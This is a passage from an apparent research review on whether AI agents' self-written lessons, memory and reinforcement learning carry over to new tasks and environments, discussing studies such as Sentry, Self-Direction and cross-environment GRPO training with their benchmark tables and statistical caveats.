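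The experiment fairly convincingly rules out that the errors were hiding a large benefit, but it doesn't show that correct lessons do harm. If correct lessons had no effect, and each score was equally likely to fall above or below the baseline, at least four out of five would fall below it about one time in five. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because a score from 80 to 134 single attempts has a standard error of roughly four to five points.

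When Zhao and colleagues read the correct lessons, they found them tied to particular steps and conditions of the source task. This is overfitting to episode history, in which an agent learns details of past episodes that don't hold in new ones. A lesson can be entirely true and still have this fault. Here are three invented lessons from the statue episode:

| Version | Lesson | Retrying the same room | In other rooms |
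|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | "The statue is on shelf 1." | The agent goes straight to shelf 1 | No use |
| Too broad | "Objects are on shelves, so search every shelf before anything else." | The agent goes straight to shelf 1 | Wastes steps when the object is in a drawer |
| Well written | "Desk lamps stand in the open, so look for one on desks, tables and shelves before opening drawers." | The agent reaches shelf 1 early | Applies whenever the task needs a desk lamp |

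All three lessons would get the agent to the statue sooner on a retry, so a recovery test could hardly distinguish them. Only the last one includes when it applies and why. It is also the hardest to get from the episode, because the agent never found a lamp. The idea that lamps stand in the open has to come from the model's general knowledge or from another episode in which the agent found one.

In BenchTrace, Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern under more controlled conditions. When the lesson came just before the test, scores on the Jericho text adventures were highest if the lesson was drawn from the tested episode, lower if it was from another attempt at the same game, and lowest if it was from a different game.

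A well-written lesson can still do harm if the agent reads it at the wrong time. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sentry* that advice about failures applies only in some situations. "Broaden the query if repeated searches find nothing" helps an agent that is stuck, but an agent that has already found a suitable product should buy it. In one of their WebShop episodes, an agent with several such rules in its context found a match, kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything.

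Sentry, a system by Ji and colleagues, keeps lessons out of the agent's context until it detects a failure in progress, such as a loop, and then shows the agent at most five matching lessons. It saves a lesson only when the agent seems to have recovered, which it judges without access to task scores. To isolate the effect of timing, Ji and colleagues collected lessons on 50 tasks, froze them, and tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 50 others. In Mind2Web Replay, the second benchmark, the agent works through recorded web pages.

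| Lessons available to the agent | WebShop reward | Mind2Web Replay, share of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.533 |
| Matching lessons, after a failure | 0.364 | 0.651 |
| The same, plus all lessons in context throughout | 0.296 | 0.599 |

The same lessons helped when the agent received them after a relevant failure, but the benefit fell by more than 40% when the agent could also see the whole collection all the time. Deleting the lessons about failures from an Agentic Context Engineering playbook similarly raised its held-out WebShop reward from 0.335 to 0.391. All of Zhao and colleagues' methods supply lessons before the agent has made any mistake, so bad timing may also explain part of their result.

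### Which extra information helped?

Zhao and colleagues then relaxed their restrictions one at a time, using Qwen3.5-27B:

| Condition | What the agent learns from | Effect on held-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Successful episodes only, on tasks it had solved three times out of three | Largest gains |
| Mix | Successes and failures on randomly chosen tasks | Gains, generally smaller |
| Feedback | Failures, with the verifier's full report | Limited gains |
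| Resume | Failures, with extra turns in the environment to investigate them | Limited gains |

Learning from successes gave the best final score on all four WebArena sites and on WebShop with SkillOpt. Zhao and colleagues argue that successes help more because they show a complete sequence of actions that works, rather than only that something didn't work. This explanation fits the statue episode, which contained no example of finding a lamp.

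The weak effect of feedback is more surprising, because the reports were detailed. On τ²-Bench, they could list every action the agent had missed, down to the street address it should have entered for a customer's order. That would be very useful for retrying the same task, but the next customer has a different address, so the agent still has to work out a general rule, such as updating the address on both the order and the account. Detailed feedback can even make it easier to write a lesson that only fits the task that failed.

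Giving agents more turns to investigate also had limited value. Agents could spend 5, 10 or 20 turns trying corrections and learn from an attempt that eventually worked. More turns generally raised scores slightly, but on the WebArena forum, ReasoningBank finished at the same level with five turns as with ten.

The comparison between successes and failures is weak because the successful episodes came from each model's easiest tasks and the failures from its hardest. Also, an agent that isn't told whether it succeeded, but assumes it did, will be right about every successful episode. The benefit of successes could therefore come from easier tasks, more accurate reflection, or having a working example.

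### Failure or difficulty?

The paper's title attributes the result to failure, but the tasks were also unusually hard for the models that learned from them. A model that fails a task three times running may not understand it well enough to diagnose what went wrong, yet the same model has to write the lesson. Some tasks may also need more steps than the limit allows, which was only 30 per task in the long ALFWorld run. The 800 tasks in that run make up more than a fifth of all the candidates, even for GLM-5.1. Even a correct lesson from such a hard task might concern an obstacle that rarely comes up in ordinary held-out tasks.

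Other experiments suggest that failures on ordinary tasks can be useful. Allard and colleagues' agent got its best score on Gaia2 when it used lessons from failures alone, and ReasoningBank did better on WebArena's shopping site when it learned from failures as well as successes. Neither experiment used tasks chosen because the agent repeatedly failed them. Allard and colleagues told their agent whether its attempts had succeeded, but its lessons still helped a little when it had to judge this itself. Learning from failure therefore can't by itself explain the lack of transfer.

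Task structure also affects whether lessons help. Allard and colleagues' lessons did not raise the success rate on τ²-Bench's telecoms tasks, which combine small faults in many different ways. The researchers suggest that a lesson about one combination is unlikely to apply to the next. Zhao and colleagues used the corrected version of the same benchmark, so some of their result may reflect how little its tasks have in common.

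A fairly simple experiment would separate the two explanations by having an agent learn only from its failures on randomly chosen tasks, with verdicts hidden and everything else unchanged. The Mix condition comes close, but it also lets the agent learn from its successes.

### Self-Direction

The strongest evidence that lessons from failures can carry over to harder tasks comes from a method that stores them in weights. In Self-Direction, by Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, an agent that fails a task writes up to 24 short examples, each pairing an instruction with a good response. Its prompt asks for examples from a variety of related situations and forbids copying the task's answer. The agent then trains a low-rank adapter on them, a small set of extra weights that the harness can attach to the model or remove. For a weight matrix W in the original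 model, the adapter gives

W′ = W + BA

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the examples adjusts only B, while W and A stay fixed. A holds 16 input directions to which W already responds strongly. B starts at zero, so a new adapter initially changes nothing. The number of trained parameters in each adapter is at most about 0.02% of the model's total, and an adapter takes about eight minutes to make on one H200 GPU.

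On a new task, the agent makes its first attempt without an adapter. If the verifier reports a failure, the harness either trains a new adapter or loads the stored one whose source task has the most similar description, and the agent tries again. If this fails, the unmodified model makes one last attempt. Kansal and colleagues mostly used Qwen3.6-27B. They tested transfer on GAIA, a set of research questions at three levels of difficulty, and on Claw-Eval, where agents work with simulated email, calendars and business software.

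| Where the adapters came from | Tested on | Solved at first attempt | Solved in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 failed Level 1 GAIA tasks | 86 harder Level 2 tasks | 35 (40.7%) | 44 (51.2%) |
| Claw-Eval operations tasks (3 adapters) | 24 workflow tasks | 18 (75.0%) | 21 (87.5%) |
| Earlier GAIA tasks in a random order (at most 3 adapters) | All 165 GAIA tasks | 60 (36.4%) | 87 (52.7%) |

Part of each gain comes from trying again. On the Level 2 tasks, one plain retry would have recovered two of the 51 failures instead of nine. That count may be low by chance, because a plain retry recovered more than 9.6% of failures across all of GAIA, which would be about five of these 51. The Claw-Eval result is based on three recoveries out of six. Two extra attempts without adapters recovered about 27% of failures over the whole benchmark, so one or two of those six might have succeeded anyway. The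 165-task result includes the final attempt without an adapter, and two extra attempts alone raised the score of a separate GAIA run by 10.9 points.

The content of the adapters seems to matter. When Kansal and colleagues loaded the least relevant one, the agent recovered only 9.6% of its GAIA failures, fewer than with a plain retry. With an adapter trained on the task at hand, it recovered 21 of 101 (20.8%). Retries with adapters reused from earlier tasks succeeded 41 times out of 282 (14.5%), although that total pools three runs over the same questions. So Self-Direction also repairs the task at hand more often than it helps with later ones, and on later tasks it beats a plain retry by less than five percentage points.

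The successful transfers make sense. For example, an adapter from a task about counting publications across researchers' online profiles later helped the agent count revisions to a Wikipedia article. Both tasks require going through every page of a long list before counting. Zhao and colleagues show that repairing the source task doesn't guarantee transfer. Repair isn't necessary for transfer either, since this adapter helped in 14 later retries in one of the runs after failing to repair its own source task.

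### Why the two results differ

The models are unlikely to be the reason. Both studies used 27-billion-parameter Qwen models from neighbouring generations, and Self-Direction also worked with the newer Qwen3.8-27B.

The biggest difference is in the scoring. Self-Direction uses a lesson only after the agent has failed, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. A bad adapter can waste a retry, but it can't lower the final score below the first attempt's. Zhao and colleagues' agents have one attempt at each held-out task, with the lessons already in context. A rule such as transferring the call after three explanations can therefore make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed. Kansal and colleagues could measure this harm by loading the Level 1 adapters for the first attempt at all 86 Level 2 tasks.

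This also means Self-Direction needs a verifier, or a user who reports failures, whenever it is used. During learning, the agent receives only notice that it failed and a broad reason, such as a wrong answer or too many steps. That is less than Zhao and colleagues' agents received in the Feedback condition, so feedback alone can't explain the better transfer.

The source tasks were also easier to learn from. Self-Direction trains an adapter after a single failure, and the agent could often have solved such a task on another attempt.

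The form of the lesson may also matter. Writing two dozen examples from varied situations pushes the agent towards a procedure and away from the details of one episode, which directly counters overfitting. On GAIA, the full method recovered 27.7% of failures, compared with 18.1% when lessons were kept in a shared text file and at most 16.7% when one adapter was trained on all the failures. These comparisons mostly measure whether the agent can fix its past failures, so they don't show that lessons stored in weights transfer better to new tasks than lessons stored as text.

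Sentry is in some ways the more convincing counterexample to Zhao and colleagues. Its lessons are text, it has no access to task scores, and it was tested on new tasks within a single attempt, where a bad lesson could hurt performance. The main differences from their set-up are that Sentry shows a lesson only after a matching failure and stores one only after the agent appears to have recovered. Because a recovery includes something that worked, Sentry's agents were learning from success as well as failure.

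## Does learning in one environment carry over to another?

Nearly all the tests of transfer so far kept the agent in the environment where it learned. In WebShop, for example, an agent whose lessons generalise badly still has the same buttons in later tasks. But an agent that moves from a simulated household to an online shop faces different commands, observations and goals.

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of whether learning carries over between environments. Each agent was trained in one of five environments and tested in all five. The agents learned through GRPO, which updated their weights using rewards for their own attempts. They wrote no lessons, so the study measures how far trained weights carry over and leaves open whether written lessons would do better. The models were also small and old, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter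 versions of Qwen2.5 from 2024.

### Trained in one environment, tested in five

Besides WebShop, SearchQA and ALFWorld, the study used TextCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items from ingredients, and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores over eight attempts per task.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
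|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training raised the score by an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it took place and 3.4 points in other environments. The 3.4-point average overstates how well learning usually carried over, because more than 60% of the total gain outside the training environment came from tests in BabyAI, where training in every other environment helped. Without those tests, the average is about 1.7 points.

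In the worst result, the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list. I would expect such an agent to struggle in TextCraft and ALFWorld too, since neither provides a list, but it improved slightly in both. The smaller model's WebShop score also rose after the same training, from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model's loss did recur, though, in agents that had learned TextCraft or ALFWorld before training in BabyAI, which lost 15 and 9 points respectively on WebShop. Giving the agent a list of valid actions in WebShop would directly test whether it depends on one.

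Within an environment, learning carried over far better. The researchers split the tasks into easy and hard ones according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. These are its scores on the hard tasks:

| Environment | No training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
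| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks provided nearly 90% of the benefit of training on hard ones. This suggests that much of what the agent learned was about the environment, such as which commands work and where things usually are. That knowledge is just as useful on hard tasks but mostly useless in another environment.

Xi and colleagues also report that training on easy tasks before hard ones gave the best results in most cases, though it had the highest overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

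### What has to match?

The study relates transfer to three differences between environments:

- **Prior knowledge.** WebShop and SearchQA require facts about the world, such as what a product is for. The other three mostly don't.
- **Observation format.** WebShop and SearchQA return structured pages, while the others return plain descriptions.
- **Action format.** The agent searches and clicks in WebShop, and searches and answers in SearchQA. ALFWorld has 13 kinds of command, including "open" and "heat", and BabyAI has the agent turn and move.

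The strongest transfer, from SearchQA to WebShop, fits this account. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, and by 7.7 points with the smaller model. In one published episode, the untrained agent pasted the entire shopping request into the search bar and got irrelevant products, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. But training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points, so similar formats alone don't ensure a large gain.

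Feedback may matter as well. ALFWorld responds to every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an untrained agent little to learn from, and Xi and colleagues blame strict checking and sparse feedback for the poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA. But by their own classification, TextCraft has the same strict checks and sparse rewards, and all four agents trained elsewhere improved there. The five environments differ in too many ways to separate these causes. A more informative test would rename the commands in one environment, change nothing else, and measure how much the training still helps.

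### Training in a second environment

The researchers then took agents trained in one environment and trained them in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Forgetting was mild, with the score in the first environment falling by 2.0 points on average. The largest loss was in TextCraft, where the score fell from 80.9 to 71.6 after training on SearchQA. This fits the earlier finding that correcting an agent's own outputs did less damage to its instruction-following than having it copy a teacher.

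Learning one environment did not make the next one easier to master. In Xi and colleagues' table of final results, sequential training scores lower in the second environment than ordinary training does in 15 of the 20 pairs, and 2.3 points lower on average across all 20. Xi and colleagues nevertheless write that it matches or exceeds ordinary training there.

Testing for forgetting only in the environments an agent trained in can also miss losses in other environments. Training in ALFWorld or WebShop alone improved the agent's BabyAI score, but training in ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7, below the untrained model's 67.0. The order of training also matters. For example, an agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while one trained in the reverse order scored 25.0.

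Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mixture of them, although the agent forgot more of ALFWorld and SearchQA over the longer sequence. Training on a mixture is therefore a reasonable way to get one agent for all five environments. The experiment held out no environment for testing, so it is unknown whether a mixture would help with a sixth.

### Larger models and more varied training

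Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at the data company Surge AI ran the closest test on a much larger model, reported in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files, browsers and the command line. They then tested it on five outside benchmarks, two of which they class as software engineering, which the training tasks did not include.

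| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon (varied tool use) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling tools) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The average gain outside the training collection is 5.4 points, not much more than in the study of small models. But it is a larger share of the gain on held-out tasks from the collection, and all five scores rose. The SWE-Bench Pro result is the most convincing, because the agent solved about 42 more of the 731 tasks. It also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts there, up from 37.5%, and added about a quarter as many lines of code as before. The habit of checking one's work could plausibly carry over from spreadsheets to software.

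But the agent may not have learned this habit from its own experience. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained on 3,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, and Mehta and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two stages. They also gave low-scoring attempts some credit for using tools and finishing normally. This credit could raise scores on any benchmark where the untrained agent gives up early. Toolathlon also shares some tools with the training tasks. All the results come from one training run, and further passes over the same 363 tasks eventually made the agent worse.

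More varied training may be a better remedy for poor transfer than more training, because an agent that learns with many sets of tools can't rely on the quirks of one. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model trained on tasks from 1,000 synthetic environments, each with its own database and about 35 tools. Its score rose by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, an outside tool-use benchmark, and by 9.8 on the retail part of τ²-Bench. However, the training used the same standard way of calling tools as MCP-Atlas, so the action format was not entirely new.

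Unfamiliar facts seem to hinder transfer less. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained search agents on articles about fictional worlds, which share no facts with the real one. The agents improved on real search benchmarks, and on newer ones they often did better than agents trained on real data. *CrossEnv* (2026) found that training also carried over to new combinations of familiar environments. Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved on workflows up to twice as long as any they had trained on, but late in training the 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse at the longer workflows.

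Another approach is to teach the agent how environments respond, as well as how to complete tasks in them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict the output of terminal commands, and its prediction score rose by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.5 for software tasks and 11.8 for search. These gains are much more even than any in the five-environment study, but they measure prediction rather than task completion. A test of task completion gave a more modest result. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained in ALFWorld completed 5.7% of WebShop tasks after GRPO alone and 10.8% when also trained to predict observations. *State2State* (2026) similarly found that practice at reaching states discovered through exploration in ScienceWorld helped more in ALFWorld than reinforcement learning on ScienceWorld's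 human-written tasks.

### Can an agent learn to write better lessons?

An agent could also start with no knowledge of a new environment but learn quickly from its first few episodes there. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) tried to train this skill directly in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*. Their method, In-context Training, uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B. One, the actor, attempts tasks, and its weights never change. The other, the reflector, reads what happened and rewrites the actor's system prompt, the instructions the actor follows on every task.

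1. The actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks of the same type.
2. The reflector reads the trajectories and the current prompt, and writes a new prompt.
3. The actor attempts a new batch with that prompt, getting one try at each task.

To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues sample several candidate prompts and have the actor replay the previous batch with each. If the batch contains tasks x₁ to xₖ, and r is the actor's reward, a candidate prompt s earns

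R(s) = (1/k) Σ r(xⱼ; s)

GRPO then trains the reflector on these rewards. Because the rewards measure repair, they could favour a prompt that fits only the replayed tasks. The design discourages this by instructing the reflector to give advice about future tasks and by requiring a single prompt to work for the whole batch.

The tests used task types absent from the reflector's training. In ALFWorld, it trained on four types and was tested on two new ones. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon rooms, it trained on four tasks, such as eating or wielding an item, and was tested on four others. Each run lasted ten rounds, and the table shows the average success rate of the best prompt from each run.

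| Held-out task type | Initial prompt | Untrained, 3 tasks | Trained, 3 tasks | Untrained, 5 tasks | Trained, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: cool an object | 13.3% | 42.4% | 49.2% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| ALFWorld: place two objects | 27.7% | 34.6% | 42.5% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| MiniHack: dark room | 35.0% | 48.4% | 51.9% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
| MiniHack: read | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
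| MiniHack: put on | 24.8% | 26.6% | 30.0% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| MiniHack: zap | 10.4% | 18.8% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

The trained reflector did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by about six points on average. This is decent evidence that the skill can improve and that the improvement carries over to new task types.

The improvement over the initial prompt is harder to judge, because the experimenters picked the best of ten prompts using the same tasks on which they report its score. On the reading task, the initial prompt's score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. The highest of ten scores is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average, so running the initial prompt ten times and keeping the best score would give about 39%. The trained reflectors reached 38.4% and 40.0%, which this selection alone could explain. On the cooling task, the same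 procedure would give only about 20%, so the prompts clearly helped there. In one example, the reflector's advice to the actor included looking for the fridge, although no training task had involved cooling. But the untrained reflector also reached 42.4% on this task, so most of the ability to write such advice existed before training.

### From dungeons to households

To test transfer to another environment, Shalev and colleagues used the reflectors trained in MiniHack to write prompts for ALFWorld.

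| ALFWorld task type | Untrained, 3 tasks | Trained in MiniHack, 3 tasks | Untrained, 5 tasks | Trained in MiniHack, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 89.1% | 86.6% | 87.8% | 83.4% |
| Examine under a lamp | 66.2% | 64.6% | 61.5% | 73.1% |
| Clean and place | 56.7% | 39.6% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| Heat and place | 25.0% | 19.4% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Cool and place | 42.4% | 27.6% | 38.8% | 34.0% |
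| Place two objects | 34.6% | 25.4% | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Average | 52.3% | 43.9% | 48.2% | 54.0% |

The reflector trained on batches of five beat its untrained counterpart on four of the six task types, with a large gain on heating. The one trained on batches of three did worse on all six. The researchers suggest that smaller batches gave fewer successes to learn from. Another possibility is that larger batches rewarded more general advice, because each prompt had to help with five tasks instead of three.

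The transfer is fragile even in the better case. The untrained reflector worked best with batches of three, and the trained one beat that result by less than two points on average. The study has no results for transfer from ALFWorld to MiniHack. Shalev and colleagues released MetaGym, a software library that treats each prompt as an action and the resulting trajectories as an observation, so other groups can run this kind of test in other environments.

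### Rewarding a lesson for what happens next

A more direct way to train for transfer is to reward a lesson for its effect on later tasks. In Chen, Shi and colleagues' *Connect the Dots* (2026), an agent works through a series of different tasks in one environment and writes a hint after each. A hint's reward depends almost entirely on how well the agent does on the tasks that follow.

One of the training games is a version of Frozen Lake with buttons labelled A to D. Each environment assigns the buttons to different directions, so the agent has to find out what they do and pass this on to later tasks. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task in a series and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The gain on the first is smaller because even a skilled agent starts that task without knowing what the buttons do.

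The same agent also improved in a game of hidden recipes and in a simulated computer terminal, neither of which it had trained on. But in the terminal, it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks in each series had little in common, so the gain may have nothing to do with learning from hints.

They also trained a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three kinds of science and engineering problem. After training, it did about as well as Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model run at low reasoning effort. The test environments were new but of the same three kinds. Before training, when Qwen3.6-27B had to find routes across a grid, it did worse on later tasks, where it could see its own hints, than on the first.

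*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3 models to improve over repeated attempts and tested them on unfamiliar mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. Increasing model size from 4 to 14 billion parameters improved results most on the third attempt and little on the first. This suggests that larger models learn more from experience, although the agent retried the same task each time.

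### Learning to use stored experience

Good lessons don't help an agent that can't use them. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned agents with two complete trajectories from similar tasks in their context. They trained the agents on the easier task types in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and tested them on harder types absent from training. The table shows success rates on the harder types.

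| Training and memory | Ministral 3-8B, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | Ministral 3-8B, ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, memory at test | 47.5% | 70.5% | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no memory | 34.4% | 21.3% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, memory at test | 67.2% | 70.5% | 28.1% | 23.4% |
| Fine-tuning with memory, memory at test | 88.5% | 90.2% | 42.2% | 29.7% |

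After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen solved 86.3% of the easier tasks but only 21.3% of the harder ones. Training with memory closed that gap in ALFWorld, so an agent can learn the general skill of following a relevant example.

These agents had a lot of help, though, because the stored trajectories came from a scripted expert and, at test time, included examples of the new task types. Memory helps much less without such examples. An untrained Ministral model solved 7.1% of the harder ALFWorld tasks when given four trajectories from the easier types, compared with 62.8% when the trajectories came from the harder types.

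Ferraz and colleagues also replaced the expert's trajectories with the agent's own first attempts at the harder tasks. In ALFWorld, all 61 of Ministral's first attempts had failed, yet the agent trained with memory did substantially better on its second try. In ScienceWorld, using its own attempts made it perform worse. This experiment tested whether the agent could correct its earlier attempts at the same tasks, rather than whether its learning transferred.

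*RetroAgent*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, trains acting and reflecting together. After each episode, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed and writes a lesson. If φ is that estimate and Φ is the best average success rate so far on the same task, the agent earns a bonus of

max(0, φ − Φ)

A failed attempt can still earn a reward for unusual progress. The agent makes half of its training attempts with stored lessons in view and half without. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method succeeded on 82.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.9% for plain GRPO. About half of that gain comes from a change in how the method adds up rewards over an episode, which alone raised GRPO to 74.7%.

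The agent solved 92.9% of tasks in new ALFWorld rooms on the first attempt, compared with 95.6% in familiar ones. After training on Minesweeper boards with three mines, it also outperformed the other methods on boards with four or five. Each test used the same environment as the training. Removing the stored lessons at test time lowered the WebShop score only from 82.3% to 77.1%, so most of what the agent had learned was already in its weights.

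### The results by level

The table sorts these experiments by the five levels of generalisation. Gains are in percentage points.

| Level | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same task retried | Ferraz and colleagues: memory of the agent's own attempts | Helped in ALFWorld, hurt in ScienceWorld |
| New instance | Zhang, Liu and colleagues: new ALFWorld rooms | 92.9% solved |
| New instance | Chen and colleagues: new environments of three trained kinds | Close to a stronger model |
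| Harder task | Xi and colleagues: from easy to hard tasks | +39.7 on average |
| New task type | Shalev and colleagues: trained against untrained reflector | +6.0 on average |
| New task type | Ferraz and colleagues: with expert examples of the new type | 90.2%, against 21.3% without memory |
| New environment | Xi and colleagues: from one environment to four others | +3.4 on average |
| New environment | Mehta and colleagues: from office work to five benchmarks | +5.4 on average |
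| New environment | Shalev and colleagues: reflector moved from MiniHack to ALFWorld | +5.8 with batches of five, −8.5 with batches of three |

Early Experience's gains in new ALFWorld rooms would count as transfer to new instances, and Self-Direction's gains on GAIA as transfer to harder tasks. The figures come from different models and baselines, so a gap of a few points between rows is not meaningful. The drop from about 40 points to about 3 is more reliable because the same researchers measured both with the same model and training method.

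None of the experiments in the table gives an agent lessons written in a different environment. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) comes close by giving coding agents memories from other kinds of coding task. The memories generally helped, and the average gain grew with the number of source domains, up to nine. They did harm mainly when the agent followed a misleading example from a different domain, trusted a false sign that its work was correct, or reused a procedure where it didn't apply. All the domains involve writing code, so they have more in common than a household and a shop do.

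The best learning method may depend on the environment. *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026) searched automatically for memory designs and found that they also worked on other benchmarks, but usually worked best on the benchmark used for the search. *AutoEnv* (2025) tested eight learning methods on 36 environments with very different rules and found that the benefit of using any single method for all of them shrank quickly as the number of environments grew.

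## How do early mistakes compound as an agent keeps learning?

An agent that learns while it works can act on a wrong lesson for as long as the lesson stays in memory. Its mistakes can build up both within an episode and from one episode to the next.

Within an episode, small risks multiply. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent, and that the agent can't undo them. The chance of getting n steps right in a row is then pⁿ. For 50 steps at 98%, that is

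0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

Neither assumption holds in real episodes. Agents can often recover from a mistake, for example by going back a page or searching again, which raises the true figure. But one mistake can also cause the next. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes web agents that plan several actions at once, such as clicking on item 31 and then typing in box 41. If the click changes the page, box 41 may no longer exist, and the next action fails too.

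By the same arithmetic, a slightly bad lesson can do a lot of harm. If a lesson lowers the success rate per step from 98% to 97%, the chance of completing 50 steps falls from 36% to 22%. If a lesson instead raises the rate to 99%, that chance rises to 61%.

A mistake persists across episodes because the agent stores something that contains it. A wrong lesson leads to a bad episode, the agent draws its next lesson from that episode, and the new lesson may repeat the error. Whether wrong lessons multiply depends on m, the average number of new wrong lessons each one produces. After five rounds of learning, one wrong lesson has about m⁵ descendants in the latest round, which is 0.03 if m is 0.5 and 7.6 if m is 1.5. Measuring m would require tracing every lesson back to its sources, and experimenters have mostly measured how wrong lessons affect success rates instead.

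### Agents copy what they retrieve

This can happen without the agent writing lessons. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that store past tasks with their own outputs and retrieve the ones most similar to a new task as examples. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a computer network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

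That correlation is weak evidence of copying, because similar tasks usually have similar correct answers. A better test is to change what goes into memory. All versions in the table started with the same 100 to 180 records, and most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

| What the agent adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
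| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did clearly worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing. Storing only correct attempts more than doubled the hospital agent's accuracy, so following past experience helps when the records are good.

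To isolate the effect of errors, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same records but replaced its own stored outputs with the correct paths. This improved its driving immediately. When the uncorrected agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that a language model approved, it fell further behind the corrected version as it worked through more tasks. When it stored only near-correct attempts, it caught up and moved slightly ahead after about 2,000 tasks.

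The growing disadvantage shows that stored errors do harm, but not how much they lead to further errors. The driving agent's memory grew from 180 correct records to more than 2,000, nearly all of them its own. As its own records accumulated, the agent would have retrieved flawed examples more often even if no flaw had caused another.

### Lessons that lead to the same lesson

Written lessons can also spread an error less obviously, by shaping the transcripts that later lessons are drawn from. The telecoms agent transferred a call because of its rule about giving up after three explanations. Under that rule, none of its later calls would contain a fourth explanation that worked. A model reading those transcripts could easily write the same rule again, even if someone had deleted the original. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction.

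One tested remedy was to keep the agent's trajectories but not its lessons. Before a task, a model could write guidance from the relevant trajectories, and the harness deleted that guidance after the task. In a comparison version, the harness stored the guidance for later tasks. Each agent learned from 50 tasks in each of ten rounds. The table shows success on held-out tasks, averaged over three runs.

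| Model and environment | No memory | Guidance stored | Guidance deleted after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% |

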